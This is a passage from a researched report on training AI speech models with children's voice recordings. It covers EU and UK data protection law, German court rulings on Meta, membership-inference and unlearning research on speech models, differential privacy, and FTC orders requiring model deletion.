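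The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. A company that described its training as research would still have difficulty showing that deleting one child's recordings would seriously impair it.

The duty to delete recordings is fairly clear. The EDPB says a voice assistant provider must be able to delete the recording and any transcript. When someone requests deletion, the provider should stop using the data for any purpose the law doesn't exempt. Anonymising the recording instead will rarely be enough, because a voice is hard to disguise and the words may identify the speaker.

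Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines, a company need not delete a trained model after a user withdraws consent, because withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. But in the same guidelines, the EDPB tells companies to use models that contain no personal data. A model that fails the EDPB's 2024 anonymity test does contain personal data, and the right to erasure should apply to that data. The company would then have to remove one child's data from the model's weights, which is technically difficult.

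### Meta's European training and the children in other people's posts

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train AI on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Adults often post about children, so leaving out children's accounts does not keep information about children out of the training data.

A German consumer association tried to stop Meta's training before it began on 27 May. It asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction on 12 May, and the court refused on 23 May, according to a translated court document published by PPC Land (2025). The judges decided that Meta did not need consent. heise online's *Urgent decision* reported that they accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that no less intrusive method would be equally effective, and that nobody could reliably anonymise data on that scale. Users had known about the plan since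 2024 and could object.

The court reached this result even though the posts might include data about minors, and Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* predicted that this would attract criticism. A user can object to Meta's use of her own posts, but a toddler in her aunt's holiday video has no account and doesn't know the video exists. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court considered the intrusion on people who cannot object fairly minor, given Meta's safeguards, and thought any specific disadvantage to them was unlikely.

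The court's approach to sensitive data is less convincing for children. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court held, though the judges were not entirely sure, that the ban in Article 9 would apply to another person's sensitive data only once that person asked for its removal. If a mother posted about her son's epilepsy, he would be protected only after he, or presumably she, asked for the information to be removed.

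The ruling was a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling in Consumer Advice Center NRW e.V* notes, and it doesn't bind other courts. It also gives toy makers little support, because the judges relied on people knowing that anyone can see a public post, and people don't expect that of a conversation in a child's bedroom.

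A second German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, found on 12 August 2025 that Meta's AI training inevitably took in minors' data when adults posted about them, according to PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections*. But the court refused a Dutch foundation's request for an injunction because the foundation had waited too long after Meta's announcement. The case leaves open whether training on children's data in this way is lawful.

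### The EU's proposal on AI training

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would add an article to the GDPR confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The member states at first opposed this in the Council of the EU. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed the new article in their draft of 15 April 2026.

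They later changed their minds, and the position they adopted on 21 October accepts the article, as Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, and would have to provide safeguards and a right to object whichever legal basis they used. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if the company had not collected them on purpose. If the company found such data, it would have to delete them or, where that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs.

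None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then agree on a text with the Council. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. In *AI*, the privacy campaign group noyb accused member states of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. That seems overstated, because the proposed rule keeps the balancing test and largely confirms what the Cologne court had already accepted. The change would help companies most against people who never learn that they could object, including many children.

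Another part of the Council's text may matter more for toys and speakers. It keeps the ePrivacy rule requiring consent to take information from devices, with exceptions for purposes such as security and a company's own anonymous visitor statistics. AI training is not one of the exceptions, so a toy maker would probably still have to ask parents for consent, even if the new article became law.

### What changes in the UK

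The UK version of the GDPR has the same legal bases and test for biometric data. Parliament set the age for consenting to online services at 13, the lowest the EU version allows. Opinion 28/2024 does not bind the British regulator because the UK left the EU before the EDPB adopted it.

The UK has also had a Children's Code (officially the Age Appropriate Design Code) since 2020. It applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even those not designed for children, and one of its 15 standards covers connected toys. Under the code, companies should put the child's best interests first, set privacy to high by default, and make clear when a device is recording. They should collect only the data they need for the parts of a service that a child is "actively and knowingly" using, and offer separate choices about the rest. Children don't knowingly take part in training, so a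 company that followed the code would leave it off until someone opted in. The code isn't a statute, so a company can depart from it without automatically breaking the law, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put part of this approach into the law itself. When designing how they process data, online services that children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support those children. The services must also take into account that children may be less aware of the risks and have different needs at different ages.

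The same Act loosens some rules that affect AI training. It confirms that scientific research can be commercial and makes it easier to reuse data for research. Developing a new speech recogniser for children might count as research if the work is genuinely experimental, but routine retraining of a product is much less likely to. Either way, a company that collected the recordings on the basis of consent generally has to get consent again before using them for a new purpose. The Act also creates a list of "recognised legitimate interests" that need no balancing test, such as responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people, but the list does not include AI training.

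The British rule on taking information from devices also has a new exception for statistics about how people use a service. Counting how often children ask for jokes could qualify, but keeping recordings of those requests would not. The Act raised the maximum fine for breaking the device rules from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### A plush dinosaur in Dublin and London

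Suppose an Irish company sells the plush dinosaur from the COPPA example to families with six-year-olds in Dublin and London. The company may answer the children's questions without separate consent, because the parents bought a toy that answers questions. To train its speech recogniser on the recordings, it should ask a parent in both cities, since a six-year-old is below the age of digital consent in both Ireland (16) and the UK (13). The difference in ages matters if a child's 14-year-old brother opens an account for the company's homework app. He can consent to the use of his data for training in London, but a parent must consent for him in Dublin.

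During set-up, the app should ask for consent to train AI on the child's recordings separately from consent to recognise the child's voice, with both options off by default. The toy dinosaur has to keep working if the parent refuses either, because consent is unlikely to count as freely given if the family must give it to use the toy. If the company's chatbot supplier wants to train on the recordings for its own purposes, the supplier becomes responsible for them in its own right and needs its own legal basis.

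A friend who comes to play is the hard case, because her parents have not agreed to anything. The EDPB says companies should use the data of people who have not registered only to carry out those people's requests, so the company must keep her voice out of the training set. To do that automatically, it would have to identify speakers by their voices, which requires explicit consent and would mean analysing the friend's voice too. A simpler solution is to train only on sessions that a parent starts in the app when their own child is alone with the toy, much as the MyST pupils held down a space bar to record. The company would get fewer recordings, but it would know whose they were and who had agreed.

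If the Dublin parent withdraws consent after a year, the company must stop training on the child's recordings and delete the recordings and transcripts, unless it has another lawful reason to keep them. It can keep using a recogniser it has already trained if the consent was valid and the model passes the anonymity test. If the consent was invalid, perhaps because the company described training only as "improve our services", the Irish regulator could order it to erase the data and possibly the model. The British regulator could investigate the London sales separately and reach a different conclusion.

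## Can a child's data be removed from a trained model?

If the Irish regulator ordered the dinosaur company to remove one child's data from its speech recogniser, the company could be sure of complying only by training a new recogniser without her recordings. Retraining is cheap for some models and far too expensive for others. Quicker methods adjust the existing model's weights. In recent tests on speech models, the best of these methods hid most signs of a speaker's recordings, but there was no proof that the recordings no longer influenced the model.

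### What a model may keep of one child

Most of what a speech recogniser learns from one child's recordings is general. For example, it gets slightly better at recognising six-year-olds' vowels, and nobody could trace that improvement to the child. The exception is memorisation, in which the weights also keep details of a particular recording.

Membership inference tests whether a certain recording, or any recording of a certain person, was in the training set. Extraction recovers the content of the training data. Membership can be sensitive even if nothing else leaks. For instance, if a developer trained a recogniser only on children with autism, anyone who showed that a boy's voice was in the training set would learn his diagnosis.

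Memorisation is hard to detect in a speech recogniser, because a good one also transcribes recordings from outside its training set. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, got around this with planted recordings, a technique from *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They had a synthetic voice read seven random words at four times the normal speed, which a recogniser cannot learn to understand from ordinary speech. They added some of these recordings to the training data once and others up to 16 times. Then they ranked how well the model transcribed each planted recording against 20,000 similar ones it had not trained on, and calculated its exposure:

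exposure = log₂(number of comparison recordings) − log₂(rank of the planted recording)

A planted recording has an exposure of 1 if it ranks in the middle and 14.3, the maximum, if it ranks first. In a model with 600 million weights, recordings planted 16 times almost always reached the maximum. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) describes a later test in which recordings planted only once had an average exposure of 4.8, which corresponds to roughly the top 4% of the ranking.

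These figures come from recordings sped up to four times normal speed, so they show that a recogniser can memorise an unusual recording, but not how often it memorises an ordinary one. Exposure stayed low when Wang and colleagues planted recordings at normal speed, but that result is ambiguous because the model could transcribe those recordings well without having memorised them. The children most at risk are probably those whose speech is unlike other people's, for example because of a speech disorder.

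### Testing whether a voice was in the training data

Researchers often evaluate membership tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Voice generators, which read any text aloud in a voice copied from a short sample, did worst. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, fine-tuned three of them on recordings of British and other English speakers. To test whether a person's voice was in the training data, they gave the generator three clips of that voice, had it say the same words, and measured how closely the result matched the real voice. The match was closer for people in the training data, and the test told them apart from other people with an AUC of 0.84 to nearly 1, depending on the generator and the recordings.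 The test required neither access to the weights nor knowledge of which clips the developer had used. Identifying whether a particular recording had been used was harder, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90.

Speaker recognition software, which computes voiceprints, leaks less information about its training data, but the leak is still measurable. If the software has trained on a person's voice, the voiceprints it computes for her tend to lie closer together and further from other people's. In *SLMIA-SR*, Chen, Zhang and Song (2023) used this pattern to test six systems, one of them commercial. With ten recordings of each person, none of them from the training data, the test identified 10.2% of the training speakers on average and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other people. If a test that accurate were applied to 1,000 children in the training set and 1,000 outside it, it would flag about 102 of the children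 in the set and one of those outside it. A flag would therefore be strong evidence that a child's voice was used in training, but the absence of a flag would be very weak evidence that it wasn't. Chen and colleagues cited a lawsuit over Alexa's recording of children as one reason for their work.

A speech recogniser can retain traces of its training speakers in its internal layers. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a recogniser on 100 speakers and examined the numbers that its successive layers compute from a recording. Using the sixth layer's numbers for recordings the model had not trained on, a simple classifier could tell that five of the speakers belonged to the training set with 75% accuracy. For a recogniser trained without those five, the accuracy was 52%, close to chance. A parent could not run this test, because it requires access to the model's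 internal layers.

Some published results probably overstate how well an outsider can tell whether a recording was used to train a model. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested two large models that answer questions about audio. On LibriSpeech, a popular collection of audiobook readings, their test reached an AUC of 0.94 for one model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that never used the model reached 0.998, because LibriSpeech's training and test sections sound different. On a collection without such differences, the AUC for the two models was 0.51 and 0.52. In *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance*, Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues (2019) identified 90.8% of the LibriSpeech examples used to train speaker identification software, but the difference in sound might explain part of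 that result.

The findings of Cai and of Ok are more reliable because both teams randomly divided speakers from the same collection. The amount of data probably explains much of the remaining difference. Cai and Ok fine-tuned on at most 100 speakers, whereas large audio models learn from huge collections and often process each recording only once. A considerate toy maker might therefore train on a few hundred volunteers instead of a million customers, which involves far fewer children but may leave a stronger trace of each one in the model.

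On present evidence, it looks unlikely that anyone could extract a child's voice from a speech recogniser. In 2023, Wang and colleagues knew of no work that had reconstructed training audio from one, and the extraction attacks they reviewed recovered only common, structured phrases. Models that generate audio are more worrying, but the evidence on them conflicts. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) reported that the developers of one such model listened to the outputs that most closely matched its training data and found no copies. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) reported a method that reduced memorisation in the same model. That model, Stable Audio Open, cannot produce intelligible speech, so neither result shows whether a voice generator would repeat a child's sentence in the child's own voice.

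None of these experiments was designed to test children's speech, and it is hard to guess whether children would be easier or harder to detect than adults. Cai and colleagues found speakers with distinctive regional accents easier to detect, which suggests that children's voices might stand out in a mostly adult training set. But they also found women harder to detect than men, possibly because women's voices vary more, and children's speech varies a great deal. Researchers could find out by fine-tuning a model on recordings of half the pupils in the MyST collection and testing whether they can tell which pupils were included.

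### Retraining without the child's recordings

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition of removal. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the recordings, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and comparing two finished models proves little. The definition instead compares distributions of models, meaning all the models a procedure could produce and how likely each is. A company has removed a child's data if training with the data and then unlearning them leads to the same distribution as training without them.

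Retraining from scratch on everyone else's data meets this definition automatically. The cost depends on the stage at which the child's recordings were used in training. If a company uses customers' recordings only for fine-tuning, it could redo the fine-tuning from the general model every month for at most about $3,000 a year, judging by the computing costs of the best entries in the 2026 competition. If a company uses the recordings in the first training of a very large model, it would have to repeat that training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls retraining at that scale often prohibitively expensive.

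Retraining also requires the company to still have everyone else's recordings. A toy maker that deletes all audio right after training protects children from leaks, but it can't later retrain the model without one child's recordings. It would have to keep the model as it is or discard it. Data protection rules encourage early deletion, so a careful company could easily end up in this position.

### Retraining only part of the model

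Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method of exact removal that requires less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). A company using SISA divides its training data into shards and trains one model on each. When a customer asks a question, the software combines the outputs of all the models, for instance by majority vote. If a parent asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard held the child's data.

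The company also divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving the weights before each new slice. It can then restart training from the last weights saved before it added the child's data.

Suppose the dinosaur company has 20 equal shards and keeps all of a child's recordings in one of them. Ten parents, whose children are spread over the shards at random, ask for deletion. The chance that a given shard escapes all ten requests is (19/20)¹⁰, or about 60%. The expected number of shards that need retraining is:

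20 × (1 − (19/20)¹⁰) ≈ 8

The company saves about 60% of the cost of full retraining. With 60 requests, it would expect to retrain 19 of the 20 shards. With 8,000 requests, it would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 and would save nothing. A large company could plausibly receive that many, since 8,000 is 1% of the 800,000 children who had Alexa profiles. Handling the requests one by one would take far more computation, because 8,000 retrainings, each on a twentieth of the data, equal 400 full ones.

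The example assumes the company sorted its data by child. If it instead assigned recordings to shards at random, deleting just one girl's 60 recordings would affect about 19 shards.

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletion requests per shard, although slicing always helps. A company can save more time if it can predict which data it will have to delete. For example, if it deletes inactive profiles on a schedule, it could put the profiles closest to their deadline in the same shards.

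SISA can also reduce accuracy, since each model learns from a fraction of the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder photo-classification task, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster and lost 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data made that loss much smaller.

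This last finding is encouraging for children's speech, because developers nearly always start from a general recogniser. A twentieth of the MyST speech that Goodarzi's team used is still about eight hours, enough for most of the improvement. Speed may be the bigger obstacle, because a toy would need 20 recognisers to transcribe each question and software to merge 20 slightly different sentences into one. A company also has to choose SISA before it starts training, so the method can't help with models that already exist.

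### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the existing model so that it resembles a retrained one. The formal standard relaxes Bourtoule's definition by allowing a small difference between the two distributions. Write D for the training data, x for the child's part of it, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. For every set S of possible models, both of these must hold:

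P[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without x) ∈ S] + δ

P[A(D without x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] + δ

For any property a model might have, the probability that the unlearned model has it can be at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ, and the same limit applies with the two models swapped. Suppose retraining without a girl's data has a 1% chance of producing a chatbot that completes her home address correctly. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, unlearning can have at most about a 1.1% chance of producing one. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned and retrained models have identical probability distributions, and the removal is exact.

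The company has to prove that its procedure satisfies these inequalities, and the proofs rest on mathematical assumptions that large models often don't meet. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all such methods are for models that sort inputs into categories, and they don't carry over easily to generative AI. The recent methods for speech are supported by test results rather than a proof.

### Unlearning speakers in a recogniser and a voice generator

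Ok and colleagues tried to make their recogniser respond to five of its training speakers as if it had never been trained on them. They first located the cluster of numbers that each speaker's recordings produced at the sixth layer. They then continued training on the other 95 speakers while pushing the five speakers' recordings away from their clusters. The table compares the result with full retraining and with gradient ascent, a cruder method that reverses the usual training step to increase the model's error on the unwanted recordings. The membership score is the result of the classifier test, and a score of about 50 is no better than guessing.

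| Recogniser | Word error rate, five speakers | Word error rate, new speakers | Membership score, five speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 7.7% | 60.1 |
| Retrained without the five | 11.1% | 7.1% | 52.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.6% | 6.6% | 64.4 |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 9.6% | 7.3% | 52.6 |

The new method gives almost the same result as retraining on the membership test. The word error rates are less conclusive because the unlearned model still transcribes the five speakers more accurately than the retrained one does, so it may have kept some of the benefit of their recordings. Unlearning also raised the membership score of the 95 remaining speakers from 70.4 to 74.8, compared with 69.8 after retraining. If the same happened with children, removing five of them would make the others slightly easier to detect in the training data.

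Gradient ascent left the recogniser unable to understand the five speakers at all. Some researchers want that outcome. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) describes unlearning one speaker from a small version of Whisper, on the grounds that a person may not want software to transcribe their voice. It would usually penalise a child, because her toy would stop understanding her after her parents exercised their right to have her data deleted. The failure could also reveal that her voice had been in the training data, because recognisers don't normally fail on only one person.

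*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to stop a voice generator from imitating particular people. The generator had been trained on 50,000 hours of English speech, and the researchers chose ten speakers with about 20 minutes of audio each. When this generator gets text but no voice sample, it speaks in a random voice. The researchers trained it further to do the same whenever the sample came from one of the ten, and to keep imitating everyone else.

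Voice-comparison software scored the similarity between the ten speakers and the generator's imitations of them at 0.708 before unlearning and 0.169 afterwards, about the score for two different people's voices. For other speakers, the similarity fell only from 0.649 to 0.631, and the word error rate of the generated speech rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. Human listeners also found that the imitations no longer resembled the ten speakers.

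Kim and colleagues also checked that the replacement voices were random. If the generator had only raised the pitch of a speaker's voice, someone could lower it again and recover the original.

A generator retrained from scratch without the ten speakers still produced speech with a similarity of 0.687 to their voices. The generator can imitate almost anyone from a few seconds of audio, even if it never trained on that person's voice. The researchers' method also worked for a speaker who had never been in the training data, reducing the similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. The method therefore blocks the generator from imitating a person's voice, but it doesn't necessarily remove any data.

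A family might well prefer the block because it prevents imitation, but it requires the company to train on the child's recordings once more after her parents have asked for their deletion. Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one person could also restrict people with similar voices, who might include the child's sister. A block based on a six-year-old's voice may also not recognise her at ten.

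### Does unlearning do what the law expects?

Bogen and colleagues argue that lawmakers and researchers use "unlearning" to mean both removal, which takes the influence of particular data out of the weights, and suppression, which stops a model from producing certain outputs. A company that achieves one has not necessarily achieved the other. With the voice generator, retraining removed the ten speakers' data, but the imitation was still almost as good. The block stopped the imitation but did not guarantee that the data had been removed.

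Even perfect removal can fail to protect a person, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has learned about the health of many people similar to someone whose data the developer removed. If a user types in what is publicly known about that person, the model may still infer their illness correctly. Suppression also has a problem, because a filter that blocks a girl's address has to store the address in some form.

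It is also unclear what a company should remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs covers family pictures, or pictures where the person is in the background. The same question applies to voice recordings. If a girl is audible behind her brother while he talks to a toy, the recording is stored under his name, and a search of her account won't find it.

The main reply is that a remedy only has to address the complaint. If a company trained on a child's recordings without permission, the wrong was using them, and retraining without them corrects that even if the new model can still imitate her. Bogen and colleagues accept this. If the parents are worried about fake recordings of their daughter, they need suppression rather than removal.

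Another reply is that the law often accepts imperfect solutions. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice decided that Google had to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues think courts and regulators could similarly treat unlearning as a reasonable best effort.

Their criticism applies most strongly to generative models. An ordinary speech recogniser produces only text, so it has few ways to expose a child, and the case for removing her data rests mainly on the lack of permission. Suppression does not remedy that, because a recogniser that passes every membership test may still get some of its accuracy from recordings the company should never have used.

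### How anyone could check

A regulator can't confirm a removal by looking at the weights because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, two models can have different weights after training on the same data, or the same weights after training on different data. Under their definition, the company has to convince the person who requested the removal that it was done.

Membership tests are better at showing that a child's data was used than at showing that it wasn't. Chen's test missed about 90% of the training speakers at its strictest setting, so a child it didn't flag could easily have been among them. A company that knows which test the regulator uses could also adjust its model until it passes. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) mentions stronger tests that compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. These are useful in research,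 but a company that has retrained its model could use the new one instead.

The most convincing evidence that a model was not trained on a child's data is a record of how the company made the model. If the company can produce its training code and the list of recordings it used, an auditor can check that the child's recordings aren't on the list and repeat the training run if necessary.

### Making removal easier in advance

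The company has to start keeping such records, often called data lineage, before the first request arrives. For each recording, it needs to know which child's account it came from, where the copies, transcripts and acoustic features are, and which models were trained on any of them. Bogen and colleagues note that training sets are rarely organised by the user the data relate to. The records are fairly cheap to keep, and without them a company can't retrain reliably or even say whether a child's data are in a model. But they preserve a link between each recording and a child, so the company has to protect them well.

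A company with good records can avoid much of the problem by deleting the recordings parents want removed before each new training run. Suppose it fine-tunes a new recogniser from the same general model every three months and retires the old one. If a parent deletes a recording in February and the next recogniser is released in April, the product no longer uses a model trained on that recording. Waiting a few weeks between recording and training, a safeguard the EDPB also suggests, would keep recordings that parents delete within that time out of every model.

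Differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can depend on any one person's data. It uses the same kind of inequality as approximate unlearning, but compares training with a person's data to training without it, and involves no unlearning step. The usual method caps how far each recording can move the weights and adds random noise. In the voice generator tests, Cai and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the AUC for identifying speakers to about 0.53 at ε = 4 and 0.54 at ε = 10.

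The formal guarantee at those settings is much weaker than the test results suggest. At an ε of 4, including a child's data can make an outcome up to about 55 times as likely, for example raising its probability from 1% to 55%. At an ε of 10, the factor is about 22,000. The guarantee also usually covers only a single recording, so for a child with 100 recordings, ε is multiplied by 100. The protection Cai and colleagues measured may be real, but it comes from the noise defeating the attacks they tried, and a better attack might reveal more.

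Noise also makes models worse. Cai and colleagues mention a loss of quality but don't measure it, and Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that differential privacy tended to make large speech recognisers unacceptably inaccurate. Wang's team therefore tested two versions that kept the cap but left out the noise, neither of which carries a formal guarantee. In their 600-million-weight model, the first almost eliminated memorisation of the planted recordings and raised the word error rate only from 4.00% to 4.09%, but training became 53% slower. The second capped the average effect of four recordings at a time. It avoided the slowdown and had an error rate of 3.87%, but it protected less well against memorisation of recordings that appeared many times.

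A cap limits the influence of the recordings that would change the model's weights most. In children's speech, these may include the unusual voices that recognisers already handle worst, so a cap could make recognition of those voices even less accurate. Developers would have to check the error rate for children with speech disorders separately, because an average across all children could hide an increase.

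Bourtoule and colleagues don't regard differential privacy as a substitute for deletion, since each person's data still contribute something to the model. Bogen and colleagues report that others think a model that depends so little on any individual already protects that person's privacy. This argument addresses a parent's fear of a leak, but not the objection that the parent never agreed to the training.

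### Models built from the first one

Developers usually build more than one model. They may fine-tune an existing recogniser on new recordings to make the next version, or train a smaller model that fits inside a toy to imitate the recogniser's outputs, which is called distillation.

When a model trained on a child's recording is fine-tuned, the recording still influences the new model, even if the new training data doesn't include it. This is why it matters so much that Amazon was allowed to keep its earlier models. Removing that influence exactly would require returning to a version saved before the model was trained on the recording and repeating every later step without it.

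In distillation, the small model starts with its own weights and learns from the larger model's answers. It may never train on the child's recording, but the recording helped shape those answers and probably leaves a fainter trace in the small model. Lomnitz and colleagues found that a form of distillation could reduce the accuracy of their membership test to chance. But a small model that nobody can link to a child may still be more accurate because of her recording, and under Bourtoule's definition the company would have to retrain it as well.

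Lineage records therefore have to cover models as well as recordings, so that the company can find every model derived from the one it has to correct. These records help only with models the company controls. If it published the April recogniser for anyone to download, it can replace its own copy, but other developers can keep using theirs and building new products from them.

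## When have authorities ordered a model deleted?

Since 2019, the FTC has ordered at least six companies to destroy models or algorithms as well as the data used to build them. Two of those orders concerned children's data. Lawyers call the remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. It avoids the technical problem of removing one child's data from a model, because the company must delete the whole model. None of the six companies fought the remedy in court, so its legal limits are largely untested.

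### The first two orders

The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, held data that an app had collected from Facebook users. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to destroy the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came wholly or partly from them. The company therefore had to destroy a formula for guessing someone's personality from the pages they liked, as well as the record of their likes. It had ten days from the date the order took effect to do so, and it also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data.

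Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the FTC's motion. The order's effect was unclear because the company had already gone out of business, as Firstpost's *U.S. FTC finds Cambridge Analytica deceived Facebook users* pointed out. Two men involved, Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix, had agreed to similar orders, according to the FTC's opinion in the case.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos and videos. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but had switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

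The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which Everalbum accepted in January 2021, gave the company 90 days to destroy all models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, including models trained on the photos of users who had agreed to face recognition. The company also needed a user's express consent before using their biometric information to train another face recognition model.

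The order defines biometric information to include recordings of a person's voice, so if Everalbum had trained a speech recogniser on the sound in users' videos, it would have had to destroy that too. But the order requires consent only for face recognition, so it would not have stopped the company from training a new speech recogniser on videos it still lawfully held.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which generally favours limits on regulation, thought the Everalbum settlement was the first time the FTC had required a company to delete intellectual property developed from improperly obtained data. The earlier Cambridge Analytica order had required much the same, but Everalbum, unlike Cambridge Analytica, was still in business. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the settlement a "course correction". Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* contrasts it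 with the agency's earlier settlement with Google and YouTube, which let the companies keep technology they had allegedly developed with children's data.

### The Weight Watchers order

The FTC first used the remedy under COPPA in 2022, against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss programme for children and teenagers, some as young as eight, recorded what users ate, how much they weighed and how active they were.

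The government alleged that the companies collected this information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. Children could easily get past the age check at sign-up, and hundreds of them later changed their age to under 13, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settles Children's Privacy Case with WW (formerly Weight Watchers)*. The companies also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to remove it.

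A federal court in California approved the settlement with WW and Kurbo on 3 March 2022. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and had 30 days to get parents' consent for the data they already held or delete it. They then had until about 1 June to destroy any "Affected Work Product". The law firm Wiley quotes the definition in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). It covers any model or algorithm the companies developed "in whole or in part" with children's personal information.

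The definition covers only information collected through the Kurbo programme, but it includes information a parent has approved. Suppose Kurbo had trained a model to suggest meals on the food diaries of 9,000 teenagers and 1,000 children under 13. If every child's parent gave consent within the 30 days, Kurbo could keep the diaries but would still have to destroy the model. It could then train a new one on the same diaries. The FTC's announcement described the duty more narrowly, as covering work product that used data "illegally collected from children".

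The companies had to confirm the destruction to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. They could keep models that another law or legal obligation required them to preserve, for example as evidence. The order also limited future retention of a child's data to one year after the child last recorded food, weight or activity.

It is unclear whether WW destroyed anything under the clause on models. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* noted no indication of which algorithms, if any, the clause covered. The companies may have had no such model. If so, the first use of the remedy under COPPA had no effect on them beyond the penalty and the deleted data.

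The clause still clarified the law for other companies by naming models. Earlier COPPA settlements had barred companies from benefiting from unlawfully collected information, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Under that wording, a parent could argue that running a model trained on the information was a benefit, but a company could reply that it no longer used the information.

### School accounts, home cameras and shoppers' faces

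The government alleged that Edmodo, which ran an online platform for schools, had relied on schools and teachers to get parents' consent without giving them enough information to do so. Under the terms Edmodo accepted in the Justice Department's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), the company had 60 days to destroy the data of accounts without valid permission and 90 days to destroy any model built with children's data collected without such permission.

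The Edmodo order, unlike the Kurbo order, exempts models built only with data for which the company had a parent's consent or a school's authorisation. Its definition of personal information includes audio files containing a child's voice, so it would have covered a speech recogniser trained on recordings of pupils without permission.

Edmodo also had to report how many accounts had given permission, refused or not answered. These numbers would give the FTC some idea of how much data the company should have deleted, but would not show which models it had trained on that data. The order imposed a $6 million penalty but suspended it based on Edmodo's sworn financial statements. Edmodo has since ceased operations, according to Loeb & Loeb's *What EdTech Companies Can Learn From the FTC's Action Against Edmodo* (2023).

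The order against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, has more exceptions. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to delete recordings that customers' cameras had made before March 2018 and that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research. Ring also had to delete models developed from that work, but only those it had identified or reasonably could identify. Under these terms, a company that never noted which recordings went into which model could have to delete fewer models.

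Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", but its chief executive had to identify the model in a sworn statement and explain why it could not be deleted. It is hard to see when this would apply to a single file of weights, which anyone with access can delete. The exception makes more sense for a model whose outputs have shaped many later models.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's case was largely about how Rite Aid used the software, including its failure to test accuracy or prevent disproportionate harm to particular groups of shoppers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The FTC announced that Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms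 developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same, which matters when a supplier has its own copy of a model.

The table compares these orders with the Alexa order.

| Order | Data | Children's data? | Data to delete | Existing models to delete | Limits on future training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles | Not singled out | All data from the app | Yes | No benefit from the data |
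| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos | Not singled out | Closed accounts' photos and videos; face templates made without consent | Yes | Express consent for face recognition |
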